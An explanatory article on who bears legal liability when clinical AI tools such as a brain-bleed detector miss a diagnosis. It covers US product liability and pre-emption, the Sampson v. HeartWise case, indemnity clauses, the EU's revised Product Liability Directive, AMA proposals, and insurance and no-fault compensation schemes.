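In a design-defect claim, the patient argues that a product was unreasonably dangerous as designed. In many states, the patient must also show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost. In the woman's case, a good candidate is software that rejects scans with thick slices. The instructions allowed thick slices, but the software flagged her scan when the hospital reran it with thinner ones.

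The hospital's tests suggest that thin slices would have let the software flag six more bleeds a year. They would also have added about 60 false alarms a year, if the hospital scans about 3,700 patients without a bleed annually. Many jurors would accept ten false alarms for each extra bleed flagged. The developer could reply that some hospitals can't easily supply thin slices and would have to do without the software if it required them.

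A failure-to-warn claim would concern what the developer knew. If its own tests had shown that the software missed a quarter of thin subdural bleeds on thick slices, stating an average sensitivity of 94% was not an adequate warning. The claimant would also have to show that a better warning would have changed what happened, for example because the hospital would have sent thinner slices.

A negligence claim concerns the developer's conduct, such as releasing an update without testing it or ignoring complaints from other hospitals. The company would hold most of the evidence. For misrepresentation, the patient generally has to show that someone relied on a false statement. The woman never saw an advertisement for the bleed detector, so misrepresentation would probably be her weakest claim.

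The missed bleed doesn't prove any of these claims by itself, because the developer never claimed to detect every bleed.

### Is software a product?

Product liability law covers only products, and American courts have often treated software as a service or as information. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software might be one when it fails to produce its intended result. In Rodgers v. Christie (2020), another appeals court refused to treat a risk score for bail decisions as a product under New Jersey law. But a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims about a chatbot's design proceed in Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025).

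A bleed detector is more likely to count as a product than a mushroom book, because it is a regulated device that performs a specific task. A language model that discusses possible diagnoses is harder to classify. If a court decides the software is not a product, the patient can still sue for negligence but must prove that the developer was careless.

### The doctor between the developer and the patient

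Most states follow the learned intermediary rule, which courts developed mainly for prescription drugs. Under this rule, a manufacturer meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor, who is expected to weigh the risks for the patient.

Advisory-only use suits this defence well. If the developer states in the instructions that an unflagged scan may still show a bleed, it can argue that it warned the radiologist, who should have searched the scan anyway. But the defence assumes that the doctor chose the product and could act on the warning. In the woman's case, whoever set up the routing most needed a warning about thick slices. The defence is weaker still for the 70-year-old man whose scan waited in the queue, because no doctor made a decision between the software's error and the delay. The defence also concerns only warnings, so it doesn't excuse an unsafe design.

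### When federal approval blocks a claim

Federal law sometimes overrides state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 prevent states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from federal ones or add to them. How much this protects a developer depends largely on how the FDA reviewed the device.

Riegel v. Medtronic (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure. The catheter had passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. The Supreme Court held that federal law barred claims that the approved device should have had a safer design or better label.

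Lora Lohr's pacemaker had gone through a much lighter review, 510(k) clearance, which mainly establishes that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), the Supreme Court let her claims proceed. It noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on such a review, compared with 1,200 hours for premarket approval.

Most AI image readers reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, so the woman could probably rely on Lohr. The developer might still argue that the FDA's specific rules for this type of software conflict with part of her claim. Even after premarket approval, a patient can sue if the maker broke a federal requirement and state law imposes the same duty. A developer whose decision support software is exempt from device law can't argue that federal device rules block a claim.

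### Sampson v. HeartWise

The closest American case shows how much can depend on what the patient's lawyers allege. Joshua Sampson was 29 when he visited a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect the previous December, and the family wanted to know whether anyone had inherited it.

According to the court's opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (Justia), the clinic used a screening programme licensed from HeartWise. Clinic staff carried out up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas, where employees entered them into software that labelled each result normal or abnormal using set protocols. No independent doctor reviewed the report before HeartWise returned it.

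The report rated the measurements from Sampson's heart ultrasound as normal. The ultrasound covered only the left ventricle, and one of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the images before Sampson died. In September a nurse practitioner discussed the report with Sampson and, according to his mother, in effect told him he was healthy. He collapsed and died 17 days later. A private autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition.

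His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. The trial court ruled for all of them without a trial. In May 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court reversed part of that judgment:

| Claim | Defendant | Result on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | HeartWise | Failed |
| Fraud | HeartWise | Revived |
| Negligence | The clinic and its doctors | Revived |
| Fraud | The clinic | Failed |

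The complaint alleged that HeartWise was negligent in misinterpreting the tests and failing to refer Sampson to a cardiologist. The licence assigned those tasks to the clinic, which kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The court accepted that a material mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient, and that HeartWise was responsible for entering data correctly and using accurate protocols. But the complaint didn't allege a mistake in the data entry or the protocols, or that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently.

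The widow's experts didn't fill that gap. One of them, a cardiologist, testified that the programme was built to screen people in their fifties. He blamed the clinic, not HeartWise, for using it on a man of 29.

The fraud claim against HeartWise concerned its website. Sampson's intake form recorded that he had heard about the clinic from his sister, but his mother testified that the family had probably looked at the website together before his visit. The majority held that a jury could find the website had helped persuade him, while one justice thought the evidence too weak. The court didn't decide whether HeartWise's marketing was false or caused the death, because HeartWise hadn't raised those points in the trial court. The fraud claim against the clinic failed because Sampson saw its sign and brochures only after arriving for his appointment.

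The negligence claim against the clinic and doctors was revived on procedural grounds, because they had never asked the trial court to rule on it. Its revival doesn't mean they were negligent.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. That was an important reason, but press coverage like this can make the case look like a simple victory for the developer, because it does not mention that there was no design claim or that two claims were revived.

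The decision therefore offers developers only some reassurance. The woman's lawyer could avoid the same problem by alleging that the bleed detector should have rejected thick slices and finding an expert to support that claim. The decision is also a limited precedent for AI, because it applies Alabama law to software that followed set protocols, not to a model that learned from data.

### Who pays under the contract?

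HeartWise's licence helped define what the company had to do for patients. Other contract clauses determine who bears the cost after a patient wins a claim. The developer may disclaim responsibility for clinical decisions or cap what it owes the hospital. It may also ask for an indemnity, the hospital's promise to cover the developer's losses.

Suppose a jury awards the woman $2 million and finds the hospital 60% responsible and the developer 40%. Normally the developer's share would be $800,000. But if the hospital had agreed to indemnify the developer against all patients' claims, the hospital would end up paying the full $2 million.

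A contract that caps what the developer owes the hospital can have almost the same effect. In a state that lets the woman collect the whole award from either defendant, she might collect it from the hospital. If the cap were $100,000, the hospital would bear the other $1.9 million. She would receive the same amount if the hospital could pay, but the developer would have much less financial reason to fix the software.

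These clauses don't normally take away the rights of a patient who never agreed to them. Courts also tend to read a clause narrowly if it makes one party pay for another's negligence.

Hospitals can bargain for better terms before they buy. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a slide presentation from a company that sells malpractice insurance to nurses, describes a "buyer's market". It recommends that buyers ask for an indemnity from the developer, adequate insurance, information for monitoring the tool, and an agreement that disclaimers in the terms of use won't apply. This is good advice, especially about insurance, because an indemnity from a start-up with no money is worth little. A small hospital may have less power than a large network to insist on these terms.

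### The EU's new product liability rules

European patients will soon have a stronger claim against developers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including cloud-based AI, as a product. Patients have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but not that the developer was careless.

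A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If its purpose is to prevent damage, the court must take into account any failure to do so. The Directive gives a smoke alarm as an example. A bleed detector is similarly used to find a danger in time, but its developer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfect detection from a tool sold with a sensitivity of 94%.

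The Directive also makes evidence easier to get. Once the patient has presented enough facts to make a claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The woman could ask for test results by type of bleed and slice thickness. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The developer fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
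- The product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury.
- An obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage.

The court must also presume a defect, or its causal role, if the patient shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure. This presumption would add little in countries where civil claimants already need to show only that something is more likely than not. It could help patients considerably in countries such as Germany, where the standard of proof is normally much higher.

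The developer can rebut all these presumptions, and the woman could still have trouble proving that earlier surgery would have spared her speech.

The Directive limits how far a developer can rely on advisory-only use as a defence. If a defect and a radiologist's mistake together cause an injury, the mistake doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient. The developer can't use a contract to exclude or limit that liability, though it can try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. It may still argue that the software was safe enough for a tool whose results a radiologist was meant to check.

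A bleed detector installed in 2024 stays under the 1985 Directive unless a later update substantially modifies it, so hospitals could have software under both the old and new rules for years. Developers can generally defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The Directive doesn't cover negligent care, but a hospital could be liable as a manufacturer if it built the software or substantially modified it.

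Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Germany's cabinet, for example, approved a bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, a patient can't enforce the Directive directly against a private developer, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue for negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient may therefore find it easier to sue the developer of a defective tool than the hospital that set it up badly.

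The UK isn't bound by the new Directive. In Great Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the older European approach, and it is uncertain whether software supplied on its own counts as a product. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, began reviewing product liability in 2025.

### What American doctors want

The AMA published a framework for clinical AI liability on 29 October 2026. It assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The association argues that physicians shouldn't have to protect patients from harm by AI when they have little control over how others build and install it. The framework also targets indemnity clauses in developers' contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable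 when clinical AI harms patients*).

Two weeks later the association went further with a new policy. Bettelheim reported that it calls for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also calls for laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose performance data and known limitations. Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors that required the use of a particular product would be responsible for its harmful errors.

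Part of this position appeared in an earlier AMA policy. According to Nashville Medical News, that policy would assign all applicable liability to whoever requires the use of AI, and would make developers of autonomous AI accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. The AMA has also argued, in its comments on national AI policy, that worries about liability make physicians hesitate to adopt AI.

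The case for protecting the doctor is strongest when the doctor had no chance to intervene. Legal and medical experts cited by Bettelheim give the example of triage software that misjudges how urgent a case is without the doctor's knowledge. Something similar happened to the man in the queue. The AMA also gives the example of an AI that bases plausible advice on incomplete laboratory results, where the doctor may be unable to check what the AI received.

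The proposal is much harder to apply to the woman's radiologist, who opened the scan and missed a visible bleed. The intended use of an advisory tool includes the radiologist's own reading. If "used as intended" requires a competent reading, the law would mostly protect doctors who weren't negligent anyway. If it requires only opening the scan and signing a report, the law would also protect careless doctors.

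The proposal could also leave patients with nobody to sue. If a state protected the doctor but kept the learned intermediary rule, the developer could argue that it had adequately warned the doctor, who would no longer have to pay. A legislature that protects doctors should therefore also limit the developer's use of the learned intermediary defence.

### Developers, hospitals and patients

Developers can argue, as HeartWise did, that their software is like an X-ray or a blood pressure monitor, which helps a doctor who then interprets the result. The comparison works for a tool that supplies a measurement, but less well for software that labels the result "normal", because the label already contains part of the interpretation.

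Bettelheim reports that AdvaMed, the device makers' association, opposes post-sale monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. This position concerns regulation more than liability.

Two Senate bills from 2025 would change developers' liability in opposite directions. The RISE Act, from June, would shield developers from many civil claims when doctors and other professionals use their AI, if the developers publish specified information about how it works. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court. The RISE Act would largely replace liability with disclosure. That would serve the woman poorly, because her radiologist couldn't have changed the slice thickness during a night shift even after reading everything the developer published.

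Hospitals generally want developers held responsible for monitoring performance, but a developer may never learn which unflagged patients later turned out to have a bleed. The woman's hospital had that information and could have used it to find the problem with thin bleeds without understanding how the model works.

Patients have less reason to care how the three parties divide the cost. They need a defendant who can pay, and their claim shouldn't fail because each defendant blames another. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts are increasingly holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. But few of those decisions concern medical care, so patients can't yet rely on that trend.

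### Three ways to pay for harm

Reforms can change who is liable, make sure that the liable party has money, or compensate patients without a lawsuit over fault.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who has reason to prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Shared liability | The clinician, hospital and developer, according to their responsibility | Each of them, for the part they control |
| Compulsory developer insurance | The insurer, funded by the developer's premiums | The developer, if its premiums depend on its safety record |
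| No-fault compensation | A fund, financed by a levy or taxes | Whoever pays more when injuries rise, or nobody if the levy is flat |

**Shared liability** gives each party a reason to prevent the errors it can most easily prevent. In the woman's case, the developer could have changed one setting for all its customers, and the hospital could have changed its routing after reviewing near misses. The radiologist could only search each scan more carefully. However, the woman may need experts in radiology, software and hospital management to establish who did what. Indemnity clauses can also undo the division of liability by requiring one party to pay another's share.

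**Compulsory insurance** protects patients when a developer has gone out of business or has too little money to compensate them. An insurer might also refuse to cover software that nobody has tested on thick slices. But as with Doctronic's policy in Utah, the insurance may pay little if the developer can avoid liability. Insurers would also struggle to set accurate premiums because so few claims have reached court, and a high minimum could keep small developers out of the market.

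No-fault compensation usually pays patients faster and with less legal work than lawsuits do. Sweden's patient insurance scheme compensates avoidable injuries without requiring proof of negligence. It still has to decide whether a missed diagnosis was avoidable, so it compares the care with accepted practice. New Zealand's public scheme covers injuries from treatment and bars most lawsuits for compensation. The United States has a narrower programme for vaccine injuries, funded by a tax on each dose.

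A similar levy on AI-assisted scans would need to reflect the risk. Suppose the woman's hospital scans 4,000 heads a year, and the software and radiologists together miss 2.1 bleeds. If a quarter of those misses cause an injury that costs the fund $400,000, the expected cost is $210,000 a year, or about $53 a scan. Thinner slices would reduce the misses to 1.2 and the cost to $30 a scan. Under a flat national levy, the hospital would pay the same amount after the change. If the levy were based on the hospital's own results, the hospital would save about $90,000 a year.

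However, a single hospital has too few serious injuries each year for its claims to be a reliable measure of safety. The fund could instead charge hospitals less if they test their software and review missed bleeds. It could also pool claims by product and charge the developer more if the same fault appeared in many hospitals.

A fund could pay the woman first and then recover the money from the developer or hospital if either was at fault. The developer and hospital would still argue about slice thickness and monitoring, and would need good logs to do so, but the woman could pay for speech therapy in the meantime.
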